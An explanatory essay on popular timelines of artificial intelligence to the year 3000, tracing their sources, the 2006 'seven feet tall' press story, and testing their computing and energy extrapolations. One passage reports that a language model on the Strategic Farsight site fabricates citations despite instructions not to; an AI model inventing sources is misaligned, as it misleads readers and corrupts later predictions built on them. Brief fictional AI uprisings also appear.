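# Timelines of artificial intelligence to the year 3000: how they are made, what supports them and how they are received

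## What a timeline to the year 3000 contains

A long-run timeline is a dated sequence of imagined events, running centuries or more ahead, which its author presents as a history of the future. A typical entry has a year, a headline and a few paragraphs written as if looking back. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a favourite subject, and timelines about it tend to start with familiar products and end with computers the size of a solar system, or with a galaxy full of minds that used to be human. They appear as online videos, websites, fan encyclopedias and articles. Their authors are mostly hobbyists, video makers and futurists (writers who specialise in possible futures) rather than AI researchers.

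The videos follow set formulas. A listing called *singularity timeline* on a video-sharing site shows about ten of them, including "the 7 stages of ai" and "the 10 stages of artificial intelligence", and most have a span of years in their titles. Two run to the year "2100¹⁰⁰", a number with 333 digits if read literally.

### The usual order of events

"Timelapse of Artificial Intelligence (2028 – 3000+)", from the YouTube channel Venture City, is a good example because it covers the whole sequence in thirteen and a half minutes. The channel's maker calls the films "mini sci-fi documentaries" in a profile in Channel Galaxy's *YouTube Channel Recommendations for people who like Venture City*. The maker's outline of this film also appears under a re-upload retitled *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*. A blog post, Technoventory's *TIMELAPSE OF INTELLIGENT RETRIEVAL* (2023), gives more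 detail. It follows the outline so closely that it is probably the film's narration, although the blogger credits nobody.

The video starts with people talking naturally to expert AIs through LaMDA, a Google language model, and beginning to give up on search engines. (By 2026, two years before the video's opening date, this was already an everyday habit.) Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, moves on from medicine to raising intelligence. Chatbots trained on the messages and recordings of dead relatives stand in for them in conversation. Artificial limbs catch a falling bottle before the wearer notices it move, and a horror game detects the player's mood and keeps the fright just below the level that would make the player quit. Later, engineers test a second internet only for machines, and world leaders discuss artificial general intelligence at the UN Security Council.

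Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work. In the narration, it emerges from a global network with quantum computers attached, and it sets its own goals. It then designs an AI more powerful than itself, which leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. At about this stage, people start to wonder whether they have reached the singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving technology makes change too fast to foresee. Venture City's video continues past that point, which is odd because, by definition, nobody can see beyond it. Many other timelines do the same.

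Its maker calls the next part the "deep future". Humans upload their minds, copying whatever makes up a person's consciousness from the brain into a computer, where it keeps running. The uploaded minds live in a simulated world, merge with AI and spread across the cosmos. They live in Dyson spheres and Matrioshka brains, terms the outline does not explain. A Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a structure around a star that captures all or most of its light. A Matrioshka brain is a computer made of several such shells, nested like Russian dolls, with each shell running on the waste heat of the one inside it.

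The narrator's opening summary dates only some of these events. Robots too fast for the human eye come in ten years and zones free of AI in 60. In 90 years, energy is rationed for humans so that the super AIs can have it. In 200 years, around 2230, people transmit human consciousness into space as data. The summary gives no dates for the nearly eight centuries between then and the "3000+" in the title.

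Other authors keep the same order. Rational Animations' *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), a video made with the campaign group ControlAI, goes from chatbots to AGI to superintelligence to "God-like" AI, and treats the last stage as a threat to human existence. The authors disagree about when things happen. This is easiest to see through the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by energy use that many of them borrow. In the popular version, a Type I civilisation can use the energy of its planet, a Type II that of its star and a Type III that of its galaxy.

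The astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev set his own threshold for Type I much lower. As Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) explains, his Type I civilization had only the energy available to humanity in 1964, when he was writing. According to Nielsen's *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), few people who use the scale have gone back to his paper, and by its definition Earth is already close to Type I.

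The futurist Dick Pelletier (2012) uses the popular version of the Kardashev scale in *Radical Life Extension*. His timeline has humanity reach Type I by 2100, start a Dyson sphere in 2350, reach Type II by finishing it in 2400, and reach Type III, command of a galaxy's energy, by 3000. On the website Future Timeline, the Dyson sphere is still under construction in 3100, and Type III arrives in the year 1,000,000. Kardashev himself thought Type II was 3,200 years off, as HowStuffWorks reports, which would put it after the year 5100. These dates differ by more than 2,700 years for Type II and by 997,000 years for Type III. Pelletier adds that experts believe most of the events on his timeline, which include time travel and visits to parallel worlds, can happen.

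### Future Timeline and its year 3000

The second video, "Future of Artificial Intelligence (2030 – 10,000 A.D.+)", comes from the YouTube channel Future Business Tech. Its description, which appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *FUTURE OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (2030 — 10,000 A.D.+)*, contains a span of dates, a link to another video on why superintelligent AI "will be unstoppable", some offers on online courses, and a list of sources with Future Timeline at the top, but almost nothing about the events on screen. A much longer film from the same channel covers AGI and quantum computers, then the merging of human minds with AI, and then starships and alien life.

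Future Timeline is the fullest of these works. William James Fox, a London-based writer, started the website in 2008 with a brief list of predictions. By the time of the redesign announced in Future Timeline (2017), Fox and a small team had extended the list from the present day to the end of the universe, and contributors were sending in ideas. In 2011 they described the work as "part fact and part fiction" in a passage that Brown (2011) quoted in *Beyond 10,000 AD* for the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think on a scale of ten thousand years. In the same passage, they described detailed research into current trends and promised references where possible.

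The home page of Future Timeline divides its timeline into four periods. The 21st century brings climate change, dwindling resources and overpopulation. In the 22nd, ordinary humans and transhumans (people who have rebuilt their bodies or minds with technology) diverge, and space settlement speeds up. In "The Far Future", which starts in 2200, humanity is no longer biological and turns lifeless worlds into computers. "Beyond..." starts in 10,000 AD and covers the fate of the universe.

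AI takes over early in this account. The opening entry of Future Timeline's *22nd century* places AI at almost every level of business, government and the military by 2100, often merged with human minds. A hundred years later, in the site's *The Far Future*, the average citizen spends most of the time in virtual reality and is far more likely to meet an AI than a living person. By the 23rd century superintelligent entities dominate business and government, and people apparently approve because the entities make policy "to benefit everybody rather than the few". They also help to restore the wilderness and bring back mammoths.

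The year 3000 has two entries in a version of the list from 2020 or later, and neither is about AI. In the first, biological humans are a small minority, and centuries of wealth since the singularity have made them seven feet tall, muscular and likely to live past 120. The second is about the Pillars of Creation, towers of gas some 7,000 light years away. Infrared observations suggested that a shock wave from an exploding star had destroyed them in about 4000 BC. Since their light takes 7,000 years to arrive, people on Earth would see them vanish in about 3000 AD.

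The timeline mentions AI again in 3100, when a "Godlike superintelligence" directs swarms of self-replicating ships as they enclose the Sun in a Dyson sphere, using material from the asteroids and the edge of the Solar System. The sphere can collect the Sun's entire output, 386 yottajoules a second, and its inner surface offers living space equal to many millions of Earths. By this date people have also settled a region nearly 1,000 light years in radius. This is hard to reconcile with the site's page for 2200 to 2225, which puts the first attempts at settlement within about 15 light years of the Sun, because the frontier would have to advance slightly faster than light between the two dates.

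The timeline has few entries for the rest of the millennium. Around 3500 the Earth's magnetic poles swap, and physicists run a particle accelerator around the perimeter of the Solar System. In 3900 the Sun leaves the thin cloud of gas it is now travelling through. In 4000 computer science becomes obsolete because there is nothing left to find out, and anyone can have any program immediately and without errors.

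That last idea closely resembles one in an older work, J.R. Mooneyham's *An Illustrated Speculative Timeline of Future Technology and Social Change*, which Mooneyham began in 1993 and was still revising in 2002. It describes a far-off age in which humanity's descendants realise all the potential of what the ancients called "computer science". The work has two halves. "Timeline" is the cautious half, and "Perspectives" holds the riskier speculation along with what Mooneyham openly calls "outright fiction". Unlike the others, Mooneyham uses a cutoff date and puts everything after the year 2600 into "Perspectives", reasoning that nobody at the start of the 21st century had enough information to support anything firmer.

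Past the line, AIs discontented with their place in society rise up in the "Peer Proof Wars", which end in something like a stalemate and in treaties that give artificial minds the same rights as biological ones. By 2851 the descendants of humanity hold a teardrop-shaped region of space, 35 light years in radius at the thick end. A rich dynasty of the 30th century races for the centre of the galaxy, and its only competitors are an elderly married couple in a ship with failing 22nd-century equipment. Mooneyham wrote partly for novelists, who could use the chronology to avoid glaring implausibilities, and invited them to borrow from it as long as they left the main characters alone.

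### How the entries thin out

Mooneyham expected the careful half of the work to gradually disappear, because in the deep future "everything must ultimately give way to outrageous guesswork". Most other authors do not say this, but a count of their entries shows the same thing.

Future Timeline's entries become sparser further into the future. It has six for the fifty years from 2200, seven for the thousand years from 3000 to 4000, and two for the next six thousand years: the opening of a time capsule in 8113 and the return of a comet in 8703. The long Future Business Tech film also gives less time to the distant future. Its chapter list, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, gives more than 88 minutes to the decades before 2100 and less than eight minutes each to the years 3000 and 10,000. No chapter falls between 2300 and 3000.

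The subject also shifts away from AI. Future Timeline's *Beyond* has seventeen entries between 10,000 and 900,000 AD, and AI is the main subject of only one. In that entry, crewless self-replicating ships reach the centre of the galaxy in 30,000 AD, and the galaxy seems to be "waking up". The others are about exploding stars, drifting space probes and a lengthening day. Future Timeline's *Beyond 1,000,000 AD* opens with a Type III civilisation whose planet-sized computers house trillions of conscious beings. It is then almost entirely about rocks, moons and galaxies, and one of its later headlines is about the erosion of Mount Rushmore.

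Fox's team can name the day, 26 July 69,163, when Mercury and Venus will cross the face of the Sun together, because planetary orbits are predictable. Their predictions about machines are less exact, and they attempt less precision the further ahead they look. Some astronomical dates are uncertain too. *10,000-15,000 AD* (2014), on the blog Future Trends 2014, looks like a copy of an early Future Timeline page and has the Sun leaving its gas cloud by 12,000 AD. The later list puts this about eight thousand years earlier, by 3900, because either the science or somebody's reading of it was revised.

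### Older histories of the future

Writers were describing the distant future long before computers. In Louis-Sébastien Mercier's French novel *L'An 2440* (1771), the narrator falls asleep and wakes up in a reformed Paris nearly seven centuries later. The Italian anthropologist Paolo Mantegazza set his 1897 novel *L'anno 3000* in the year 3000 itself, when a young couple tour a united world by air. Both books describe a single date. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) is much closer to the modern timeline because it is a chronicle, covering some two billion years and eighteen human species. Stapledon solved the thinning problem by including several time charts, each covering far more years than the one before.

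The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Far Future* distinguishes images of a future that grows out of what people do today from those of an ultimate future, to which present concerns are usually irrelevant. Writers could not depict the second kind scientifically until they understood the Earth's great age, an idea that the geologist Charles Lyell first popularised in the 19th century. Mercier and Mantegazza belong with the first kind, while Stapledon's book moves from the first to the second. An AI timeline also does this, and can do so in under 15 minutes. Between Stapledon's book and these timelines, popular culture continued to imagine distant futures. Michigan Public's *The 1,000-Year Calendar* (2013) mentions the film *Waterworld*, set around 2500, and the Zager & Evans hit "In the Year 2525".

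Some present-day authors use dated lists for fiction. Orion's Arm's *Technology Timeline*, part of a shared fictional universe, begins with aliens travelling to the stars about 120 million years ago. Contributors write their own centuries for *Timeline (Earth 3000)*, one project on Future Wiki, a fan site of nearly 12,000 pages. These timelines look much like Future Timeline, so the format alone doesn't show how seriously an author means an entry.

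### Forecast, extrapolation, scenario, story

Four words help to sort the entries.

A forecast is a statement about the future, with a date and a probability, that people can later judge true or false. Long-run timelines contain hardly any forecasts, because their entries almost never include a probability. The closest is an entry that Fox's team added in February 2018 for Sony's launch of the PlayStation 5 in 2020. It lacked only a probability, and Sony launched the console in November 2020.

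An extrapolation extends a measured trend, assuming it continues at the same rate or along the same curve. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) reports an extrapolation of energy use by Jiang and colleagues, who used a formula of Carl Sagan's and estimated that humanity would reach Type I in 2371. Future Timeline predicts that in the early 23rd century starships will run on antimatter and the world will make tens of thousands of tonnes of it a year. According to a footnote, this figure comes from extending the long-term trend in production. The starting point is a single gram a century earlier, so production would have to grow at least ten-billionfold in a hundred years.

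A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, not necessarily the most likely one. Scenarios often come in sets whose members contradict one another. The Millennium Project's *Millennium 3000 Scenarios* has six for the year 3000, including "Still Alive at 3000", "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix" and "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire". Before writing them, the project's researchers asked a panel to rate how plausible it was that various factors would matter in a thousand years. OnlySky's *Three visions of the year 3000* likewise includes both a thriving world and a collapsed one. A long-run timeline taken as a whole is usually a scenario too, but it presents a single path, in the past tense, without marking it as one of several.

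In a story, the author invents events for their interest and does not claim that they will happen. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, printed a short story called *Many Zeros Ahead*, in which kindly robots outlive humanity, reach a million years into the future for a statue of a great general and find that it portrays a cockroach. Mooneyham's "Perspectives" has an entry about a rogue AI of the 27th century that doesn't know its war is over and sets out to stop an old couple on their way to the galactic core. The entry has a date and a place in the sequence, but it is a story because its author classed it as one.

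Future Timeline's entry for 2220, headlined "Moore's Law is reaching its physical limit", predicts that a computer weighing one kilogram will perform 5.425 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. (Moore's law is the long-observed doubling of computer power every couple of years.) The figure has a sound basis in physics, as it comes from a paper in *Nature* on the ultimate limits of computation. The physics does not determine when computers will reach that limit, so for the date Fox's team cite a line from *Life 3.0*, a popular book by the physicist Max Tegmark, about getting there "in a couple of centuries". They put the gap between the limit and a leading supercomputer of 2018 at 33 orders of magnitude, which is about 110 doublings. Closing it in two hundred years would require one doubling about every 22 months.

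Up to this point the entry is an extrapolation with an upper limit. However, a machine working at that rate would give off heat like a thermonuclear explosion, according to the entry, in which super AIs solve the problem with "new physics". No measured trend supports that solution, and without it the computer would destroy itself when switched on. The entry is therefore probably better described as a story that contains a sound number.

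## Where the entries come from

Fox and the other writers of Future Timeline number their references, so a reader can trace a predicted event to its sources. The 2220 entry on the limits of computing cites a scientific paper, a popular book and a ranking of supercomputers, which is more than most entries have.

### One page and its footnotes

Future Timeline's page for 2200 to 2249 has six entries and fifteen notes. Four cite Wikipedia, for two nearby stars, Pluto, and a diagram of Pluto's interior. Four more cite Future Timeline itself, two for its blog and two for its entries on earlier years. The other seven cite NASA, *Nature*, the TOP500 list of supercomputers, a Gallup poll, a chart of American household spending, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The access dates run from February 2009 to 31 December 2025, so the page has built up over almost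 seventeen years.

Fox's team cite the 1988 *Star Trek* episode "The Neutral Zone" for the end of money. In their timeline, people are free of "traditional economic and monetary systems" by 2200. In the episode, set in 2364, a starship captain explains much the same thing to a 20th-century financier who had been frozen and has just been revived. Fox's team have therefore moved the change more than 160 years earlier. They also credit the new abundance to "replicator technology". In the show, a replicator is a machine that makes food and objects on demand.

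The other notes are more respectable, but most of them support less than they seem to. Six are about stars and planets, where the sources are good and the facts fairly settled. For people and machines, the typical note documents something about the recent past, and the writers supply the rest. The prediction that city centres will be deserted in 2200 because everybody is at home in virtual reality cites a 2012 blog post about a worldwide decline in physical activity. The entry that has food and clothing essentially free cites a chart of spending from 1950 to 2012 for the falling cost of such things. The prediction that Christianity will have almost vanished from American culture by 2240 cites a Gallup story headed "This Easter, Smaller Percentage of Americans Are Christian". (The access date given for that story, 11 February 2009, is two months before Easter that year, so it is probably a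 typo.) All three sources are real and relevant, but they cover a period about two centuries before the events predicted.

Apart from *Star Trek*, the outside sources seem to supply only two dates in the 23rd century or later. One is the period when Pluto will be closer to the Sun than Neptune, which astronomers can calculate. The other comes from Tegmark's remark about "a couple of centuries".

A different problem is that some notes cite only other entries on the site. According to the entry for 2200, the average working week in developed countries had fallen to 20 hours by 2100, and the note on that figure reads "See 2099". The note on the figure for antimatter production likewise cites the entry for 2130. These cross-references avoid repetition, but they also use a guess about the 22nd century as evidence for a guess about the 23rd.

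The page's biggest claim about AI is that superintelligent entities will take over business and government. It appears in the entry for 2210, which is mainly about rewilding and has no references.

Some dates on the page for 10,000 to 900,000 AD, which has twenty notes, come from simple addition. Fox's team quote a book on disasters by Randall Bell, who estimated that the ground under Chernobyl's fourth reactor would need 20,000 years to become fully safe. Adding that to 1986 gives roughly 22,000 AD, the date of the entry. They also quote a news report that the star Betelgeuse will hit a wall of dust about 17,500 years from now, and the page puts the collision in 19,500 AD.

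The page's only entry mainly about AI has the galaxy "waking up" in 30,000 AD. Future Timeline takes the image from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist best known for *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and its note quotes him on how the "dumb matter and energy around us will wake up and become sublimely intelligent". Kurzweil gives no date in the passage. The year was probably chosen because the centre of the galaxy is 27,000 to 28,000 light years away, so ships leaving in the next few centuries at almost the speed of light would arrive at about that time. Neither the quotation nor the travel time is evidence that anybody will build the ships.

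One note on this page cites no source. In the timeline, the star Eta Carinae explodes and fires jets of gamma radiation that cause mass extinctions on other worlds. The writers explain in the note that Earth survives because it probably won't be in the line of fire, and that if it is, a Dyson shell or something similar will probably protect the Solar System by then. The Dyson sphere is their own invention for the year 3100.

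### Seven feet tall by the year 3000

The height and lifespan that Future Timeline gives biological humans in the year 3000 match those in a story that newspapers and broadcasters ran in 2006 about a supposed study of human evolution. The story's history is unusually complete because the scientist supposedly behind the figures has spent years disowning them.

In the summer of 2006 Bravo, a British satellite television channel for men, commissioned an essay on the future of humanity from Oliver Curry of the London School of Economics. Curry had recently completed a doctorate on morality as a set of evolved adaptations for cooperation. The essay was science fiction, written to illustrate some points of evolutionary theory for television executives, according to an account he sent in 2014 to Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne's website. Bravo then issued a press release that presented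 the essay as science, but did not release the essay itself.

Reporters therefore had only the release to go on. The headline of The New York Sun's *Scientist* predicts brown-skinned giants who live to 120 by the year 3000. The article describes a "study", and an "analysis of technological, biological, and environmental trends", by an evolutionary expert. It says men will average between six and seven feet tall, with squarer jaws and deeper voices. Humans will then decline because they rely too much on technology and medicine, and a hundred thousand years from now they will split into a tall, clever elite and a short, grubby underclass. The BBC led with the split, under the headline "Human species may split in two".

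The same split appears in H.G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, in which humanity has divided into the Eloi and the Morlocks. The Sun's reporter noticed the similarity and took it as a sign that Wells "may not have been too far off the mark", but a simpler explanation is that Curry had read Wells.

The date comes from the question Bravo asked. The Sun reported that it was how humans would evolve over the next 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years. A thousand years from the start of the 21st century is 3000, and there is no biological reason to treat that year as the peak of the species. The Sun's reporter calculated the date for the longest interval in the same way and wrote that the human race would have divided "by the year 102000".

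Coyne reviewed the BBC's version before hearing from Curry, and took it for a real theory, though a hopeless one. Coyne pointed out that a thousand years is only 30 to 40 human generations, so evolving to be a foot taller in that time would need strong selection, with taller people consistently having more children. Coyne knew of no evidence that they do. People in Japan grew several inches taller after the Second World War, but this took only a generation or two and was due to better food. Future Timeline's entry confuses evolution with this kind of growth when it claims that better healthcare, education and living standards will cause humans to evolve into giants.

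Curry's denials have done little to stop the story. The *Daily Mail* ran it again on 26 October 2007, a year after the first round, and the Drudge Report, a widely read American news site, gave it a top position. In response, *Debunking the commercial press*, an article on the science news site Phys.org, printed a statement in which Curry called the coverage "a wildly distorted version of what I had written" and declined to endorse it. The article dates the statement to nine days before the *Mail* story, so it may be from 2006. In 2014 the old BBC report returned to the BBC's most-read list, as it did every few years. Curry, who called the whole business "a recurring professional nightmare", could not explain why it kept returning.

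Later accounts omit most of the figures' history. Ora's *How tall will humans be in 3000?*, a page on a question-and-answer site, gives the height as 1.83 to 2.13 metres, "based on projections made by Dr. Curry", and warns that genetic engineering might change the result. It does not mention Bravo or fiction, and the conversion to metric makes the range look more exact than it was. Other companies have since used the year 3000 for publicity, most famously with "Mindy", a hunched model of a future human.

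### A line about computer science

Fox's team probably took their entry for 4000 AD, the end of computer science, from Mooneyham. They wrote that the field would reach "its ultimate potential", and Mooneyham wrote that humanity's descendants would realise "all the potential" of it. The wording is close and the prediction is an odd one to make about computer science in particular, though two writers could have had the same thought, since the idea that a science might one day be complete is old. Any borrowing went from Mooneyham to Fox, because the copyright notice on Mooneyham's page ends in 2002, six years before Fox started the website.

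Mooneyham would have had little reason to object, because the copyright notice allows anyone to copy the text for non-commercial purposes if they include the notice and a link. Mooneyham gave no year for the completion of computer science and kept it in the speculative half, "Perspectives". Future Timeline gives it a year and uses the same layout as for the return of a comet.

Mooneyham explained that material for the nearer future came from the news, and the page lists about thirty outlets, from CNN and *New Scientist* to Slashdot and *British Archaeology*. For everything after 2600, Mooneyham mainly extended "previous trends and storylines" from the timeline's earlier centuries, including the fictional ones. Fox's "See 2099" is a tidier version of the same method. The method makes a timeline more consistent, which may make it more convincing to readers, but it adds no information about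 the future.

### What the video makers use and how they earn

Future Business Tech, the channel that made "Future of Artificial Intelligence (2030 – 10,000 A.D.+)", belongs to Tim Enalls, who has worked in business intelligence and data science for more than a decade. In its profile, he says he writes and researches every video and promises "well-researched content that you won't find anywhere else".

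The source lists under the videos are short. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the AI film lists Future Timeline first, then Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and *The Future of Humanity* by the physicist Michio Kaku. The foundation's *The World in 3000* gives nearly the same list for another film, with Kaku's *Physics of the Future* added. The sources for the long film about the world in general, in a repost headed Future Business Tech's *The Future of the World (2030 to 10,000 A.D.+)*, also include articles from *Wired* and *Science* on chips that use light instead of electrons. Those articles can support predictions about the 2030s, when such chips might reach the market, but they offer little support for predictions about the year 3000.

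These lists name whole books and a whole website, so a viewer who wants to find the source of a particular event has to search hundreds of pages. The sources also overlap. Future Timeline relies on Kurzweil for the awakening of the galaxy, and Enalls lists both. A viewer who finds the same idea in both may mistake Kurzweil's idea for one that two researchers reached independently.

The video descriptions show how Enalls earns money. Viewers can support the channel through Patreon, a site for regular donations, or follow links to discounted courses from Udacity and Brilliant and to Jasper, an AI writing tool advertised as helping users write five times faster. According to a disclaimer, some of the links are affiliate links, which pay a commission when a viewer buys something, and Enalls earns from purchases on Amazon. The books in the source lists also have Amazon links, so they probably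 bring in income too. Each description links to another video, and the film about the year 3000 leads to one about the year 10,000.

Enalls gets paid when people watch and click, which happens within days, but nobody will be able to check the entries for centuries. A maker who spent an extra month on the evidence for the year 3000 would see little return for it. Earning money this way isn't unusual on YouTube, and it doesn't make any entry false.

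YouTube's rules do not change this much. In July 2025 the company renamed its policy on "repetitious content" as one on "inauthentic content", and made it clearer that channels cannot earn advertising money from mass-produced videos, such as those that repeat a template with little variation. The videos can stay up. The policy looks like it is meant for series such as the "stages of AI" films, although films can share a formula without breaking it if each has substance of its own. YouTube lets creators use AI tools. Since 2024 it has required them to label realistic synthetic footage, but it exempts clearly unrealistic scenes, which presumably include a galaxy full of thinking planets. These rules cover how people make videos and whether viewers could mistake the pictures for real events, so a maker can follow all of them and still invent every date.

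### Timelines from search engines and language models

In 2011 Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, compiled a timeline of the future from Google search results instead of making his own predictions. For *Future Timeline*, which has no connection with Fox's website, he searched for phrases such as "by the year" and "in the year" followed by each year from 2012 to 2100, and recorded what came up on the first page of results.

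The joke is that the resulting timeline is a mess. Newspapers become obsolete and die out in 2017, 2022 and 2078. The US Social Security trust fund runs out five times. Oil runs out in 2055 and "again" in 2060, and Jesus returns in 2018 and 2023. Serious projections appear beside prophecies because both match the search phrase. Munroe left out one prediction, about white people becoming a minority in the US or Britain, because articles announcing it appeared for almost any year.

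The years from 2091 to 2099 have no entries, while 2100 has eleven. People who write about the distant future choose round numbers, so the dates in such a list partly reflect how humans count. In the comic's AI entries, computers pass the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation) in 2029, and humans and machines merge in 2045. These entries look like shortened versions of a forecaster's work, and Kurzweil has made both dates famous.

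A language model learns from much of the same text, but it produces a single fluent answer instead of a list of search results. Contradictions that are obvious in Munroe's comic can disappear in that answer. In 2024 the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon asked ChatGPT to describe humans 10, 100 and 1,000 years from now, "given trends in biological, cultural, and technological evolution", and illustrated the answers with the image generator Midjourney. His question, reported in *AI Predicts Human Evolution* (Cannon, 2024), closely resembles the one Bravo put to Curry, including the thousand-year span. Anyone can now get such an answer in seconds, without a commission or a press release.

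Sheldon Pacotti, a novelist and game writer, has built a website on this principle. Strategic Farsight is a timeline of AI-written predictions, which Pacotti had wanted for decades as a resource for writing hard science fiction, much as Mooneyham wanted one for other novelists. A visitor types a question about the future, and the model writes a short paper on it. Questions can cover scientific discoveries, inventions, products and events that somebody can estimate, such as the first colony on Mars, but not incidental matters, such as who will star in the next James Bond film. Registered users can also change an assumption, for example by supposing that commercial space travel advances 20% faster than expected, and the model adjusts the dates on the timeline. The first three such reports are free.

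Pacotti acknowledges that the model fabricates some citations, "sometimes from the future (!)", despite instructions not to invent sources. Other citations are exact, and some are plausible but have links that don't work. Pacotti advises readers to use the site for intellectual stimulation and to check everything.

A false citation does more damage here than in a single chat, because visitors can save a prediction to the public timeline if they think it is well argued. The model then uses the saved entry in later answers. Pacotti presents this as a way for the system's knowledge to grow, and it may be one if visitors check the sources first. If they judge an entry mainly by how sensible it sounds, an invented paper can end up supporting a second prediction. Mooneyham and Fox's team have also built later entries on earlier ones, but they knew which parts they had made up.

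### Kurzgesagt's published sources

Some popular videos about AI are better documented. Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated explanatory films, published a long source document for its 2024 video on AI and the history of intelligence. The document opens by naming three people who gave feedback: Jonathan Richard Schwarz, an AI researcher at Harvard; Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time; and Robert Miles, a doctoral student in computer science at Nottingham. Kokotajlo and Miles are both known for warning about the dangers of AI, so the reviewers were experts but not a neutral panel, and viewers can tell this from the names.

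The studio also discloses that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, sponsors it and supports some of the organisations whose work the script draws on, including OpenAI and the research group Epoch AI. The studio says the foundation had no influence on the content. Viewers have to take that on trust, but they at least know about the possible conflict of interest.

The rest of the document goes through the script a line or two at a time. The sources for each passage appear below it, usually with the supporting text quoted, so that readers can compare the two without finding the original. The writers sometimes add a comment where the evidence is weaker than the narration suggests. For example, the narration describes human intelligence slowly turning from narrow to general, and the writers concede underneath that nobody can know exactly when general intelligence appeared.

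The quotations also expose weak sources. To support the claim that flatworms had the earliest brains, about 500 million years ago, the document quotes a book chapter that reports a continuing dispute over whether the first animals of that general type had brains at all. It also quotes a web page that gives flatworms as an example of hydras. The two belong to different branches of the animal kingdom, so a reader who knows some zoology can spot the mistake from the quotation alone.

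## What happens when measured trends are extended for centuries

Most entries in a long-run timeline are not supported by numerical data. For the few that are, a reader can extend the measured trend and check whether it reaches the predicted level by the predicted date.

Nearly all of these trends are exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as savings do at compound interest. The most convenient measure of its speed is the doubling time. For slow growth, this is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so something growing at 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. The time a trend will take to reach a distant level is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that level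 to today's value.

Writers about the far future often quote doubling times without calculating what they imply over long periods. According to 21stCenTech's *What Will the World Be Like in 3000 and Beyond?*, human knowledge once doubled every 1,500 years, now doubles every twelve months and will soon double every twelve hours. The post gives no source. At one doubling every twelve hours, a single bit would grow in nineteen weeks into more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). The writer is more cautious about energy, saying that using the Sun's whole output by the year 3000 "seems impossible", but partly qualifies this in the next sentence.

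### Computing at its limit in 2220

The one-kilogram computer in Future Timeline's entry for 2220 comes from Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). Lloyd, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how fast a computer could run if engineering were no obstacle.

In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, and more energy makes the change faster. For a system with average energy E, the minimum time is πħ/2E, where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A logical operation, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1, is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram can supply at most the energy equivalent of its whole mass, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's E = mc². Putting that into the formula gives the timeline's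 figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The machine's design doesn't change this limit, because dividing the energy among a thousand processors makes each of them a thousand times slower.

Future Timeline has computers reaching the limit by 2220, about 110 doublings after a 2018 supercomputer. That requires a doubling every 1.8 years, close to the two years Lloyd gives for Moore's law, so the date roughly follows from the trend. But it is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. Computers would reach the limit in about 2183 with a doubling every 1.5 years, 2293 with one every 2.5 years, and 2348 with one every three years.

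An error in the limit itself would change the date much less. If Lloyd's figure were a thousand times too high, the trend would need ten fewer doublings and would reach the limit only 18 years sooner. Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". The physics in the entry is solid, but the date depends mainly on how fast engineers keep improving computers.

The comparison is also slightly unfair because a 2018 supercomputer weighed around 300 tonnes and the computer of 2220 weighs one kilogram. Allowing for weight adds about 18 doublings. But supercomputers are ranked by arithmetical operations, each of which takes thousands of the elementary steps that Lloyd counts, and allowing for that removes ten or more doublings. Lloyd compared one laptop with another and found a gap of forty orders of magnitude. He reckoned that Moore's law would close it in 250 years, or by about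 2250, if it continued that long, which he thought "highly unlikely".

The power requirement is a bigger problem for the entry. Any computer makes errors and has to get rid of them as heat. Lloyd calculates that even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, the one-kilogram machine would need 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output of about 3.9 × 10²⁶ watts. Even a finished Dyson sphere could not quite run one of these computers. Fox's team puts them in "mainstream use" by 2220 but doesn't have anyone enclosing the Sun until 3100.

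Lloyd also calculated a less extreme limit for ordinary matter that stays intact. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. At Future Timeline's pace, computers would reach that speed in about 2160. The last sixty years of the trend would then depend on controlling something Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

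### All the energy of the Sun

The prediction of a Dyson sphere in 3100 is easier to test, because historians have figures for energy use going back centuries. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times larger, so our energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it.

The date when humanity would use as much power as the Sun produces depends on which past growth rate is extended. In Centauri Dreams, Robert Gray, who searched for radio signals from other civilisations, rated humanity at 0.58 in 1800, 0.61 in 1900 and 0.72 in 2015 on a decimal version of the Kardashev scale. Converted to watts, these ratings imply that power use grew by about 0.7% a year in the 19th century and 2.3% a year from 1900 to 2015. The table starts from 20 terawatts in 2026 and extends each rate until power use equals the Sun's whole output. The last three rows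 work backwards from dates in the timelines.

| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Energy use, 1800–1900 | 99 years | about 6400 |
| 1% | Kardashev's assumption | 70 years | about 5100 |
| 1.5% | Energy use, 1800–2015 | 47 years | about 4080 |
| 2.3% | Energy use, 1900–2015 | 30 years | about 3370 |
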